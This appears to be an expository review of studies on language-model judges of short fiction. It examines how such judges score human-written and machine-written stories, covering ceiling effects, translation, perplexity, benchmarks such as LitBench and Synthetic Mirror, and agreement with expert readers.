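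The judge also gave all 100 machine-written stories full marks for effectiveness, fluency, originality and value, so the same limit applies there. On these dimensions, the gap is only the number of marks the human-written stories lost. Five different generators received identical scores, so the judge could not have ranked them on a leaderboard. Novelty has the largest gap partly because the judge gave the human-written stories lower marks there, which made a larger gap possible.

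The wording of the scale may have raised the judge's scores. Readers used a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), while the judge's prompt defined 5 as clear and unambiguous evidence of the quality being rated. A competent story can show clear evidence of detail without being excellent, so a 5 would fit the judge's instructions.

The ceiling also makes the p-values hard to compare. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two sources were really alike. For overall creativity, the readers' gap (0.11) and the judge's gap (0.10) are almost the same size, but their p-values are 0.569 and 0.004. The judge's p-value is much lower because its scores hardly vary, while the readers' scores vary so much that a gap of 0.11 could easily arise by chance.

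Tutone and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all 200 scores and checks whether one source tends to rank higher. Since every machine-written story scored 5, the result depends almost entirely on how many human-written stories scored lower. A rough calculation from the reported mean and p-value suggests about eight did, so some 192 of the 200 stories probably received full marks for creativity. The significant result is good evidence that the judge scored the two sources differently, but not that it rated most of the human-written stories as less creative.

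### Prompts, lengths and readers

The Reddit users and the models answered different premises. The researchers drew both sets of premises at random from the same corpus, so neither group should have had easier material on average, but the difference adds noise and makes it impossible to compare a human story with a model's story on the same premise. Unlike the models, the Reddit users also chose which premises to answer.

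The models had to write between 200 and 500 words, a limit that did not apply to the Reddit users. For comparison, the forum stories in LitBench average 550 words. If the human-written stories in this sample were also longer, a judge that prefers length would have favoured them, so length bias is unlikely to explain the judge gap. The effect on the readers is harder to predict, because some may have enjoyed a fuller story while others may have tired of an unedited one.

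Translation is a more serious problem. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native speakers of Italian, and the website offered every story in English and Italian. The five generators translated their own stories, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human-written ones, so anyone who read a human-written story in Italian read a language model's wording. The translation may have removed mistakes and awkward phrases or flattened a distinctive style, and either would make the two sources more alike. If the judge read the English versions, part of the difference between its scores and the readers' could come from the translation. Tutone and colleagues recorded the language of each evaluation but combine the two languages when reporting scores.

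Each story had about 2.2 human ratings on average. That is enough for a rough comparison of two groups of 100 stories, but the difference between readers' overall creativity ratings for the two groups has a margin of error of about ±0.25. The study could therefore have missed a modest reader preference for either AI or human stories. The researchers also did not separate readers with literary training from the rest, so the result is weak evidence about expert readers.

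The definitions of usefulness and effectiveness both refer to how well the story answers its premise, but the judge's prompt contained only the story. The researchers say that readers also evaluated only the narrative text, so neither the judge nor the readers could properly check a story against its premise. This may be why usefulness was the only dimension on which the judge's scores stayed well below the maximum, since the judge was told to give a 3 if the text was too ambiguous to judge.

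Tutone and colleagues describe the judge's preference as self-preference. That term usually means favouring text by the same model or model family, but the judge was a Llama model and none of the five generators was. Their result is better described as a preference for machine-written stories in general, or for some quality that these stories shared. With only one judge, the study cannot show whether other models share this preference. The researchers chose an open model so that others could repeat the work within ordinary computing limits, and they list the lack of proprietary judges as a limitation.

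### Predictable text and high marks

The study also compared the scores with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability P to each token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln P over all tokens)

If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10, as if each token were drawn from ten equally likely options. The more predictable the text, the lower its perplexity.

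Tutone and colleagues used the judge model itself to measure each story's perplexity, or how unpredictable its text was to the model. The judge tended to give less predictable stories lower scores on all eleven dimensions, even surprise and originality. The negative correlation was weak for surprise and creativity and moderate for originality and novelty.

The readers' scores showed a weaker pattern in the same direction. Their strongest correlations with perplexity were −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration. Inventive wording raises perplexity, but so do misspellings and garbled sentences, which unedited forum stories are likely to contain.

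These correlations cover both sources together, so they may only reflect other differences between the sources, as may the regression weights for the five-sentence stories. Tutone and colleagues repeated the analysis within each source. Among the human-written stories, both the readers' and the judge's scores still tended to fall as perplexity rose. Among the machine-written stories, perplexity had only a very weak positive correlation with the judge's scores. The judge had given most of those stories the same score, so there was little variation for perplexity to explain. The pattern among the human-written stories is consistent with predictability causing high scores but does not establish that it does.

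### Ranking one human-written story against another

A judge that favours machine-written stories might still be able to tell a good Reddit story from a poor one. Tutone and colleagues tested this by computing Kendall's tau between the judge's and the readers' scores for the 100 human-written stories. Tau was highest for elaboration (0.31), and was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The correlation was not statistically significant for effectiveness, novelty, surprise or usefulness.

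The judge's creativity scores were nearly all ties, which affects what a tau of 0.23 means. Without ties, it would mean that the judge and the readers put about 61 or 62 pairs in 100 in the same order. But if only eight stories scored below 5, the judge gave the two stories different scores in about 15% of the possible pairs. A tau of 0.23 would then mean that it agreed with the readers on roughly four-fifths of the pairs that both ranked. On this estimate, the judge's main failing was that it seldom distinguished between stories. The estimate rests on very few stories, though, and the readers' own order was also unreliable, with about two ratings per story.

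LitBench avoids ties by asking for a choice between two stories. Its test set contains 2,480 pairs of human-written stories posted after the start of 2023. Fein and colleagues left out pairs with similar numbers of upvotes. They kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, so extra time to collect votes could not explain its lead. They also balanced the pairs so that the longer story was the more popular one half the time.

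Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, chose the more popular story in 73% of pairs. GPT-4.1 managed 70%, and Llama-3.1-8B only 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then trained reward models, which are judges that learn from examples of human choices. One type gives each story a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r of A − r of B)))

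Training adjusts a reward model so that it gives higher scores to the stories people preferred. After training on 43,827 pairs of stories, the best reward models reached 78%. They were small, with about 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The 73% in LitBench and the tau of 0.23 in the Italian study are not directly comparable. LitBench contains only pairs with a clear winner, chosen by at least a dozen or so voters, while the Italian figure includes stories that two readers may have found equally good. The studies also used different judges and scoring methods, which adds to the difference.

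Neither figure shows whether judges rate AI-written fiction above human-written fiction, because both come from comparisons between human-written stories. Skill at ranking those stories did not fully carry over to machine-written ones. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write many stories for each of 40 premises, and one of the reward models picked the best and worst for each premise. In an online study, 46 crowd workers preferred the reward model's top choice 57% of the time and its bottom choice 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had chosen well between human-written stories, did no better than chance on the machine-written ones.

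### Upvoted stories against a small model

In another experiment, a model judge mostly chose the Reddit stories. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of training generators and used the judge to measure progress. For each of 200 premises, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the better of two stories: a high-scoring human-written one from a curated version of the corpus, and one by a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

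Training with the researchers' method raised the generator's share of wins from 2% to 22%, so the judge still preferred the human-written story in nearly four-fifths of the comparisons. No people rated the stories, so the judge's preference can't be compared with that of human readers.

During training, a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared the generator's stories with human-written ones, and the generator earned a reward for winning. The researchers' own method also required stories that a second model could not easily tell from human work. Without this requirement, the generator won slightly more often, but its stories were much more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human-written ones. GPT-5.5, which also labelled the stories' style, classed about 30% of the stories produced without the requirement as overly descriptive or overwritten,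 but almost none from the other training methods.

The result does not contradict the judge gap that Tutone and colleagues found, because the two comparisons used different stories, models, judges and instructions. Damani and colleagues compared popular Reddit stories with those of a small model, while Tutone and colleagues compared randomly chosen Reddit stories with those of five leading models. GPT-5.5 had instructions to penalise clichés and generic phrasing, and not to treat polish, length or ornate language as merits in themselves. The Llama judge received only a definition and a scale.

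## Stories by published authors and trained writers

When a judge rates a model's story above one from Reddit or a paid volunteer, the higher rating may be correct, but that is harder to argue when the human writer is a published author. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) compared stories from *The New Yorker* with stories that models wrote from the same plots. Experts rated the magazine's stories far higher, but the model judges agreed with the experts about as often as expected by chance. In a later benchmark, several judges chose a model's imitation over the published author's paragraph in most pairs.

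### Fourteen tests for a short story

The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which date from the 1960s, assess how people think during a task, such as finding unusual uses for an object. They score people on four dimensions: fluency (how many ideas they have), flexibility (how varied the ideas are), originality and elaboration (how much detail they add). Chakrabarty and colleagues adapted these dimensions to score finished stories. They asked eight specialists, including professors of creative writing, a novelist and a screenwriter, what to look for under each dimension. The specialists made 126 suggestions, many of which overlapped, and the researchers grouped them into 14 yes-or-no questions called the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. A story's score is the number of questions that get a "yes".

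The researchers then chose 12 *New Yorker* stories of 1,000 to 2,400 words by authors such as Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. GPT-4 summarised each plot in one sentence, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from the summary. The models' stories were too short, so the researchers repeatedly asked the models to expand them until each was within 200 words of the original. This meant length could not explain the results, though up to 20 rounds of expansion may have made the stories more repetitive.

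Ten other experts rated the stories: four university teachers of creative writing, two literary agents and four writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA). Three of them read each group of four stories, unlabelled and in random order. They did not know that every group contained one human-written story and three machine-written ones. They answered the 14 questions for each story, explained each answer, ranked the four stories and guessed who had written them. The table shows how often the experts answered "yes" to six of the questions, and the average for all 14.

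| Question | *New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the pacing appropriate and balanced? | 94.4% | 61.1% | 52.8% | 8.3% |
| Does the ending feel natural and earned? | 91.7% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 8.3% |
| Is the story free of clichés? | 91.7% | 19.4% | 44.4% | 2.8% |
| Is the form original? | 63.9% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Are the characters developed enough? | 61.1% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
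| Is there meaning below the surface? | 88.9% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Average of all 14 | 84.7% | 30.0% | 27.9% | 8.7% |

The reader gap is about −55 percentage points for the best generator and −76 for the worst. The experts ranked the *New Yorker* story first in 89% of 36 rankings. They agreed moderately on single questions (0.41, where 0 is chance) and more closely on how many tests a story passed (a correlation of 0.69). These results are much firmer evidence of expert opinion than the two graduate students provided for the five-sentence stories.

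The experts' beliefs about who wrote a story seem to have had little effect on the test results. They usually recognised the GPT stories as machine-written, so a dislike of AI could have lowered those stories' marks. But they more often attributed Claude's stories to an amateur than to a machine, and Claude's stories passed only slightly more tests than GPT-4's.

A bias toward literary fiction is harder to dismiss. The specialists who devised the questions came mostly from literary fiction, and they refined their suggestions with a *New Yorker* story in front of them. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may reflect Western, highbrow taste. A good genre story with a traditional form and a single point of view would lose marks, so the gap may be smaller for other kinds of fiction.

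### Model judges on the same tests

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 then answered the 14 questions for all 48 stories. The prompts explained each question and told the model to reason before answering. For the question about setting, for example, the model first had to list details that appealed to each of the five senses. The researchers compared each answer with the majority vote of the three experts, using Cohen's kappa:

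kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa was 0.02 for GPT-3.5, 0.04 for GPT-4 and −0.01 for Claude. The highest value on any question was 0.31, for GPT-4 on clichés. Including examples of expert answers in the prompts for a couple of the questions made no appreciable difference.

A judge that answers at random gets a kappa of about zero, and one that answers "yes" for every story gets exactly zero, so a kappa near zero doesn't mean that a judge prefers machine-written stories. GPT-4 may have done something like answering "yes" every time. Its kappa was zero, to the precision reported, on five of the 14 questions, as it would be if it gave all 48 stories the same answer. Asking a model to list a story's sensory details before judging them could easily push it towards "yes", which would make it the lenient judge described in the first section.

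A clear preference for the machine-written stories would usually make kappa negative, because the experts passed so many more of the human-written ones. Suppose a judge passed 90% of the machine-written stories and 70% of the human-written ones, but otherwise answered at random. If the experts' answers matched their average pass rates, the judge's kappa would be about −0.08. None of the three averages is that low. Claude's kappa was between −0.11 and −0.23 on four of the five fluency questions, which might indicate such a preference, but with 48 stories and 42 kappas, a few values of that size could arise by chance. Kappa does not measure how many stories from each source a judge passed, so the judge gap in this experiment is unknown.

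Later researchers got better agreement by changing the judge's task. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) had the judge analyse each story and rate it against a reference story, instead of answering "yes" or "no" about the story alone. The judge put 75% of pairs in the same order as the human raters. *CreativityPrism* (2025) gave its judge one positive and one negative example for each question. It kept only the questions on which the experts agreed at least moderately and the judge passed a test of whether it could replace a human rater. The 2023 judges therefore failed partly because of their prompts, but neither result measures whether judges prefer human-written or machine-written stories.

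### Choosing between an author and a model

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) tested that preference more directly. Its Writing Quality Benchmark combines five sets of paired texts, with 4,729 comparisons in all. One text in each pair counts as better, and a judge's accuracy is the percentage of comparisons in which it picks that text.

One set, Synthetic Mirror, contains 280 paragraphs from short fiction in the *New Yorker* by authors such as Alice Munro, Jhumpa Lahiri and Annie Ernaux. A model summarised each paragraph and noted its tone, style and length. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then each wrote a paragraph from that description, in the author's style. The judges compared the resulting 560 pairs in both orders. The author's paragraph always counts as the better one.

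Three other sets help to interpret the result. Style Mimic pairs a famous author's paragraph with an imitation by an MFA student, and the author's again counts as better. LAMP-test contains machine-written paragraphs and versions that people or models had edited, ranked by three professional writers. The last set uses the stories and expert rankings from *Art or Artifice?*. (The fifth, from a website where users vote on chatbot answers, has no human-written texts.)

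| Judge | Author against model | Author against student | Drafts and edited versions | *Art or Artifice?* stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 47.7% | 37.8% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 39.5% | 67.3% | 40.3% | 68.8% |
| OpenAI o1 | 25.8% | 68.7% | 39.8% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 47.3% | 39.2% | 54.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 67.7% | 67.5% | 41.4% | 85.4% |
| Skywork reward model | 90.3% | 34.0% | 54.2% | 68.1% |
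| Reward model trained on writers' edits | 99.8% | 67.3% | 72.6% | 80.6% |

The judges in the first four rows of the "author against model" column scored well below chance, which means they could tell the two sources apart and consistently preferred the machine-written text. GPT-4o picked the machine-written paragraph in 92.5% of comparisons. A judge that could not tell the paragraphs apart would score about 50%, and so would one that always picked the first, because every pair appeared in both orders. Sampling error is far too small to explain the result, since the standard error is about 3 percentage points even if only the 280 original paragraphs count as independent.

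GPT-4o's preference can't be only for its own writing. It wrote half of the machine-written paragraphs and Claude wrote the other half. Even if GPT-4o chose all of its own, it must also have chosen at least 85% of Claude's. DeepSeek-R1 wrote none of the paragraphs and still chose the machine-written one in about two-thirds of comparisons.

At least one of these judges, o1, had some ability to rank human prose. When it compared a famous author with a student imitating that author, it picked the author 69% of the time. But it preferred a model's imitations to the author's own writing, picking the author only 26% of the time.

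Some judges preferred the human-written paragraphs. OpenAI's o3 chose the author in about two-thirds of comparisons, and the Skywork reward model, which its developers had trained to rate general chatbot answers, did so in 90%. GPT-4o's score rose from 7.5% to 39.5% when its prompt included five worked examples, so it still preferred the machine-written paragraphs, but much less strongly. Most of these judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models may differ from them as much as o3 differs from o1.

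### Did experts disagree with the judges?

No expert rated the pairs in Synthetic Mirror. The benchmark counts an award-winning author's paragraph as better than a model's imitation. This is reasonable on average, but some of the 560 imitations may be better than the originals, and a judge loses marks for correctly preferring those. Still, a very large number of the imitations would have to be better to justify GPT-4o's 92.5%.

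Judging single paragraphs also puts the authors at a disadvantage. Their paragraphs come from longer stories and may refer to people or events introduced elsewhere, whereas the models wrote standalone paragraphs from summaries. A judge may therefore have found the originals fragmentary for a reason unrelated to the quality of the prose.

No judge scored below 50% on the *Art or Artifice?* set, which has whole stories and real expert rankings. These scores combine human-machine pairs with machine-machine pairs. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that a quarter of the pairs are human-machine, but four stories make six pairs, and three of those include the *New Yorker* story, so the share should be half. If so, GPT-4o can't have favoured machine-written stories here as strongly as it favoured machine-written paragraphs. If it had chosen the human-written story in only 7.5% of the human-machine pairs,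 it would have scored below 54% overall even with perfect accuracy on the rest, but it scored 56.2%. With only 72 different pairs, the estimate is imprecise, but the most likely explanation is that its preference was much weaker on whole stories.

LAMP-test's edited paragraphs also have real rankings by writers. On these, the five general-purpose judges in the table, including o3, scored between 38% and 41%, which means they tended to choose the version that the writers had ranked lower. This confirms that the judges' preferences in prose differ from those of professional writers, even when every text began as a model's draft. Because all the texts share that origin, the result doesn't measure a preference for AI-written prose over human-written prose.

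### A restaurant in Tours

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* gives one example of a model choosing its own paragraph over one by Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. Both paragraphs describe a daughter and her father eating in a restaurant where the staff treat them as inferior.

Ernaux places them in a brightly lit room in Tours with mirrors on the walls and sophisticated customers. She mentions white, tasteless food made with "pig slop", then resentment at the contempt shown to people who were not smart enough to order "à la carte". The prose is plain, and the complaint is about a particular meal.

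In the model's version, the father and daughter sit at the group table, and the waitress barely looks at them. Looking back, the narrator calls this "the precise moment when social class became visible to me", in a pot of yogurt and the waitress's averted eyes.

The judge chose the model's paragraph, describing it as more focused and saying the narrator's "evolving realization" gave it emotional depth. The judge criticised Ernaux's paragraph as fragmented and its descriptions as literal.

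No expert rated this pair, and the benchmark only assumes that Ernaux's paragraph is better. But the experts in *Art or Artifice?* passed only 3 to 11% of the machine-written stories on meaning below the surface, and several complained that the models' characters explained their feelings outright. A narrator who announces that she has just noticed social class does much the same. These experts would probably have faulted the explanation that the judge credited as depth, because it leaves no subtext.

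The experts also assessed clichés in another group of stories, about a woman called Barbara. One praised the *New Yorker* version for details such as Barbara sliding down her sunglasses and everything going darker. GPT-3.5's version failed for saying that reality hit Barbara "like a tidal wave" and that she went on to "heal wounds". Claude's version avoided stock phrases, but the expert found its ideas hackneyed.

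The researchers chose the Ernaux pair to illustrate their point, and the judge was rating its own work. The pair shows how a judge and an expert could disagree, but one example can't show how often they disagree for this reason.

### Judges trained on writers' edits

Nine of the ten reward models that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained preferred the human-written paragraphs in Synthetic Mirror 88% to 100% of the time. The tenth, a version of Llama that only gave scores, preferred them 45% of the time. The researchers trained the models on 1,000 examples from a set of 1,282 machine-written paragraphs that expert writers had edited to remove clichés, needless explanation and other faults. Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. Some models were trained to choose between two paragraphs, some to score one, and some to do both.

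A model can achieve near-perfect accuracy on Synthetic Mirror without judging quality, because the human-written paragraph is always the right answer and detecting AI is enough. Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, scored 100% even though it doesn't assess quality. When both paragraphs were human-written, Pangram's accuracy fell to 47%, while the best reward model reached 67%. That model had therefore learned something about quality as well as how to recognise AI writing.

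The researchers also tested the reward model with nine professional writers. For each of 100 machine-written drafts, the writers ranked the draft, a randomly chosen edited version and the edited version the reward model scored highest. The writers' preferences matched the reward model's 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when its scores differed by more than one point. All these texts were machine-written, so distinguishing AI text from human text, as Pangram does, could not have produced the agreement.

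In a further test, Chakrabarty and colleagues retrained the model with 180 human-written paragraphs. They gave every paragraph by an award-winning author a 10 and every published paragraph by an MFA student a 7.5. The retrained judge gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and various language models medians between 4.8 and 6.6. The researchers take this gap as evidence that models write far worse than trained authors, but the judge's preference partly reflects the high scores they had assigned to published human writing in training. The test does show that training can reverse a judge's preference between human and machine writing.

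### Marking phrases instead of choosing a winner

A judge may do better when it has to identify particular words. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 26 professional writers to closely read passages of about 400 words. Half the passages came from *New Yorker* fiction and half from two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. The writers rated whether phrases made sense alone, fitted the context and were novel. A phrase counted as creative if it met all three criteria.

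The writers found human-written phrases creative more often than AI-written ones. In a smaller follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the odds that a phrase counted as creative were about half as high for each model as for the human authors. These estimates are rough, with only five passages from each model, but the experts still preferred published fiction after two years of progress in language models.

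Saakyan and colleagues then gave model judges the same reading task. Each judge had to copy out the phrases in a passage that seemed novel or, in a separate task, the ones that did not fit. They scored the judges with F1, which combines the share of a judge's choices that matched an expert's with the share of the experts' choices that the judge found. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-5 scored 41 out of 100 for novel phrases, against 10 for phrases picked at random. For phrases that did not fit, it scored only 14, against 2 for random choice.

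The next test was whether these phrase counts could predict which passage an expert would prefer. Three expert writers had compared imitations of famous authors by MFA-trained writers with imitations by language models. (Whether people always side with the trained writers is a separate question, which Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested with fine-tuned models.) For each pair, the researchers divided GPT-5's count of novel phrases by the number of words in the passage and took the difference:

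difference = (novel phrases in A / words in A) − (novel phrases in B / words in B)

They entered this difference into a logistic regression, which estimates the odds that an expert prefers A to B. Each one-unit increase in the difference, as scaled in the regression, multiplied those odds by 1.88 (the odds ratio; p = 0.014). An increase of that size would raise an expert's chance of choosing A from 50% to about 65%. The standard error implies a 95% range for the odds ratio of roughly 1.1 to 3.1, so the effect could be slight or large.

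This is evidence that model judges can recognise what experts value when human and machine texts are compared. However, GPT-5 only marked phrases, and the researchers turned the marks into a score, so it never had to say which passage was better. Smoothness, a tidy ending or length can improve an overall verdict, but they are much less likely to raise the number of novel phrases per word.

The result also doesn't measure the judge gap. Passages with more marked phrases tended to win, but that doesn't show whether GPT-5 marked more phrases in the human-written passages overall. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4o and o1, so the improvement could come from the model instead of the task. Asking GPT-5 for an overall verdict on the same pairs would separate the two explanations.

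The Creativity Index, a much simpler measure, predicted the same expert preferences nearly as well, with an odds ratio of 1.66. It scores a text by how few of its word sequences appear in a huge collection of existing writing. Adding GPT-5's counts to the index improved the predictions only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. GPT-5 may therefore have been partly detecting unusual wording, which a program can find without judging whether the wording is effective.

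GPT-5's marks for phrases that did not fit had no detectable relation to the experts' preferences. This is a serious weakness in a judge of machine-written fiction, because the more unusual the two OLMo models' phrases were, the less likely they were to fit their context. The human-written passages did not show this pattern. Newer models make similar mistakes. In one passage by GPT-5, a character says the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The wording is new, but the paper lists it as an example of an expression that did not fit.

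## Longer stories, and a judge that ranked human writers at or near the top

*Agents' Room* (Huot, Amplayo and colleagues, 2024) compared human-written stories of about 1,400 words on average with stories from eight systems built on a Google model. Expert readers preferred the human-written stories. The model judge also ranked them above the output of almost every system, but it put one system nearly level with the human writers. In a later test on Chinese web novels, by contrast, the judge placed the leading models alongside the best of the novels, although no human readers checked the models' chapters.

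### Stories from a writing workshop

The human baseline, called Tell Me A Story, came from workshops that lasted three to four weeks. The 28 writers made up their own prompts, drafted stories and revised them after comments from other writers. A workshop leader then gave a second round of feedback and could ask for more changes before approving each story. Writers generally finished no more than two or three pieces a week, mostly science fiction and fantasy. The collection has 230 stories, and the researchers kept 55 of them for the test.

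The prompts are about four times as long as those in the WritingPrompts corpus. One asks for a story of around 2,500 words about a woman who tours the American Southwest in her food truck and comes home to find a ghost. He loved her cooking when he was alive and wants to give her business advice. The story must not be scary, and she accepts his help in the end.

People and generators wrote to the same prompts, which meets one condition of a fair test. The human writers still had an advantage, because they could choose a premise that suited them, while the generators had to follow someone else's plan.

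### Eight ways to use one generator

All eight systems used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and inexpensive model. Two produced the whole story in one go. The other six used the researchers' own method, named after television writers' rooms, which splits the work among "agents", copies of the model with different instructions. Four planning agents describe the central conflict, the characters, the setting and the plot. Five writing agents then write the story in order, from exposition to resolution, each using the plans and the text so far.

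The researchers tested the planning agents with a single writing agent, the writing agents without any planning, and both groups together. They ran each version once with instructions alone and once after fine-tuning (further training) on Tell Me A Story.

| Writer | Average words | Unique words | Repeated three-word phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 1,439 | 50% | 16% |
| Whole story at once | 1,207 | 45% | 29% |
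| Whole story at once, fine-tuned | 1,193 | 44% | 28% |
| Planning agents | 926 | 44% | 30% |
| Planning agents, fine-tuned | 856 | 45% | 24% |
| Writing agents | 3,278 | 35% | 48% |
| Writing agents, fine-tuned | 3,129 | 36% | 46% |
| Planning and writing agents | 3,034 | 35% | 45% |
| Planning and writing agents, fine-tuned | 3,006 | 34% | 46% |

Longer texts repeat more phrases, which explains part of the high repetition in the last four rows. But the systems that produced shorter stories than the human writers also had higher repetition.

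### The readers and the judge

The readers were writers or had a degree in a field such as literature. They saw a prompt and two stories in random order, then chose the better story, or called the two about the same, on plot, creativity, development and language use. A fifth question asked which story they preferred overall. The human group and eight systems make 36 pairings, so with 55 prompts and five questions, one reader for each pair of stories would give 9,900 ratings, which is the total Huot and colleagues report. Three readers rated each item in a sample of 150, and their agreement was 0.46, where 0 is chance.

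The readers were probably not fully blind. One commented that it was interesting to see what "the model would generate", so at least some knew they were reading machine-written fiction. This knowledge may have helped the human-written stories.

The judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model from the same family as the generator. Its prompt set out the same four criteria and asked it to assess both stories in detail before giving a verdict on each criterion and overall. The prompt described both stories as "system-generated", which was false for the human-written ones but gave the judge no reason to favour either source.

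Unlike the readers, the judge did not receive the writing prompt, so it could not tell whether a story met one of its criteria, which rewarded original elements that the prompt had not mentioned. This probably mattered little for the other criteria, since the researchers had told the readers to judge the writing and not how well it followed the prompt.

### Turning wins into a ranking

To get from thousands of separate choices to a ranking, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each writer a strength s, a positive number, and assumes that the chance of writer i beating writer j depends only on their two strengths:

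P(i beats j) = s of i / (s of i + s of j)

If the human writers have a strength of 3 and a system has a strength of 1, the model predicts that the human-written stories will win 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% of their comparisons with the system's stories. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 6 and 2 would give the same prediction. The formula is equivalent to the one for the LitBench reward models, with s equal to exp(r).

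A computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. It starts with a guess and adjusts the strengths until each writer's predicted number of wins equals the actual number:

wins of i = sum over all opponents j of (comparisons of i with j) × P(i beats j)

The Bradley–Terry model is most useful when some writers have never been compared directly, because it can estimate their relative strength from opponents they share. Here every writer was compared with every other on all 55 prompts, so, ignoring ties, the model ranks them in the same order as their total wins. Its strength estimates also indicate how far apart the writers are.

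A writer can therefore come first without beating the runner-up. Suppose the human-written stories won 80% of their comparisons with seven of the systems and 45% with the eighth, for a total of about 333 wins out of 440. If the eighth system won 75% of its comparisons with the other seven, it would have about 319 wins and come second, even though the judge preferred its stories to the human-written ones 55% of the time. First place shows that a writer did well against the field as a whole, which included some weak systems.

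### What the rankings showed

The readers ranked the human-written stories above those of all eight systems. The human-written stories led on every criterion, but by less on language use. Among the systems, the readers preferred those with writing agents, and the two fine-tuned versions did best.

The judge ranked the human-written stories and those from the combined planning and writing agents above the rest, with no strong preference between the two. Huot and colleagues present these rankings as a chart, and the win rates in their tables compare only machine systems, so they don't report an exact win rate for human-written against machine-written stories. With 55 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so even a 55% to 45% split would be compatible with no preference.

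This is much closer to agreement than the reversal that Ismayilzada and colleagues found with five-sentence stories. But the judge favoured one system more than the readers did, rating it almost level with the human writers, whom the readers rated clearly above every system. A bias towards machine-written stories could cause this, and so could inconsistent verdicts, which pull all win rates towards 50%.

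The researchers also report how well the judge's results correlated with the readers'. They used Spearman's rho, a rank correlation based on the difference d between the two ranks of each item:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

By system, the correlation (rho) between the judge and the readers was 0.62 across 45 results, one for each of the nine writers on each of five questions. It was highest for creativity (0.85) and development (0.83).

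Even a high correlation of this kind is weak evidence about the judge gap, because eight of the nine writers are machines. The human writers' place in the ranking is much better evidence. A judge could rank the eight systems in the same order as the readers do, move the human writers from first place to fifth, and still get a rho of 0.83, the same as the real judge's result for development. The human writers' rank would change by 4 and four systems would each move up by 1, so the squared differences would add up to 20 and rho would be 1 − 120/720.

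On individual ratings, rho was only 0.41. Liu and colleagues also find high correlations for ranking systems and moderate to weak ones for single stories in the research they survey. Part of the reason is that people also disagree about single stories. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), people and models rated 200 stories on criteria from narrative theory. The average human rater's correlation with the other two was 0.40, and a Gemini judge's correlation with the median of all three was 0.44. The tasks differ, but by that standard 0.41 is not a poor result.

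The judge was also consistent, preferring the same story 90.2% of the time when Huot and colleagues reversed the order of the two. That is well above GPT-4's result in the earlier test by Zheng and colleagues, although that test used nearly identical answers, which made a steady choice harder. Consistency also doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since one that always chose the longer story would score 100%.

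### Did length decide the ranking?

The system that the judge ranked level with the human writers produced about 3,000 words per story, roughly twice the human average. Ranking by length alone would have put the four systems with writing agents first and the human writers fifth. The actual ranking was different, so length was not the only factor, but it may still have helped the long stories enough for one system to match the human writers.

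In the appendix, the judge compared stories from the untrained version of that multi-agent system with stories from four other ways of prompting the same model. It chose the multi-agent stories in 67 to 89% of comparisons. Those stories were also longer than the alternatives, which averaged between 965 and 1,130 words, so the preference could reflect better planning, greater length, or both.

The researchers checked whether readers preferred longer stories and found that readers chose the longer one in about 51% of pairs, excluding ties. That average does not rule out a moderate preference for length among the machine-written stories, because it combines pairs with opposite results. Readers preferred the human-written stories to multi-agent stories twice as long, but preferred those multi-agent stories to the shorter ones from simpler systems. The paper reports no equivalent figure for the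 judge.

### Why the human-written stories did well here

Pairwise comparison probably helped the judge tell stories apart. In the experiment by Tutone and colleagues, direct scoring produced so many perfect marks that most differences disappeared. Gemini 1.5 Pro could answer "Same" instead of choosing a story, but it seldom did. The percentages in the appendix suggest at most three ties in 55 comparisons for any question.

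The format can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also made pairwise choices when it favoured imitations of *New Yorker* authors. Writing an assessment first doesn't reliably prevent this preference either, since o1 and DeepSeek-R1 reason at length before they answer and still favoured the imitations.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges on whole stories, also reports that existing reward models tended to favour machine-written stories over human-written ones. Judges were given 1,133 sets of four stories and asked which story in each set was best. Most of the stories came from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some came from the WritingPrompts corpus. GPT-4o, the best of the ready-made judges, picked the preferred story 66.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

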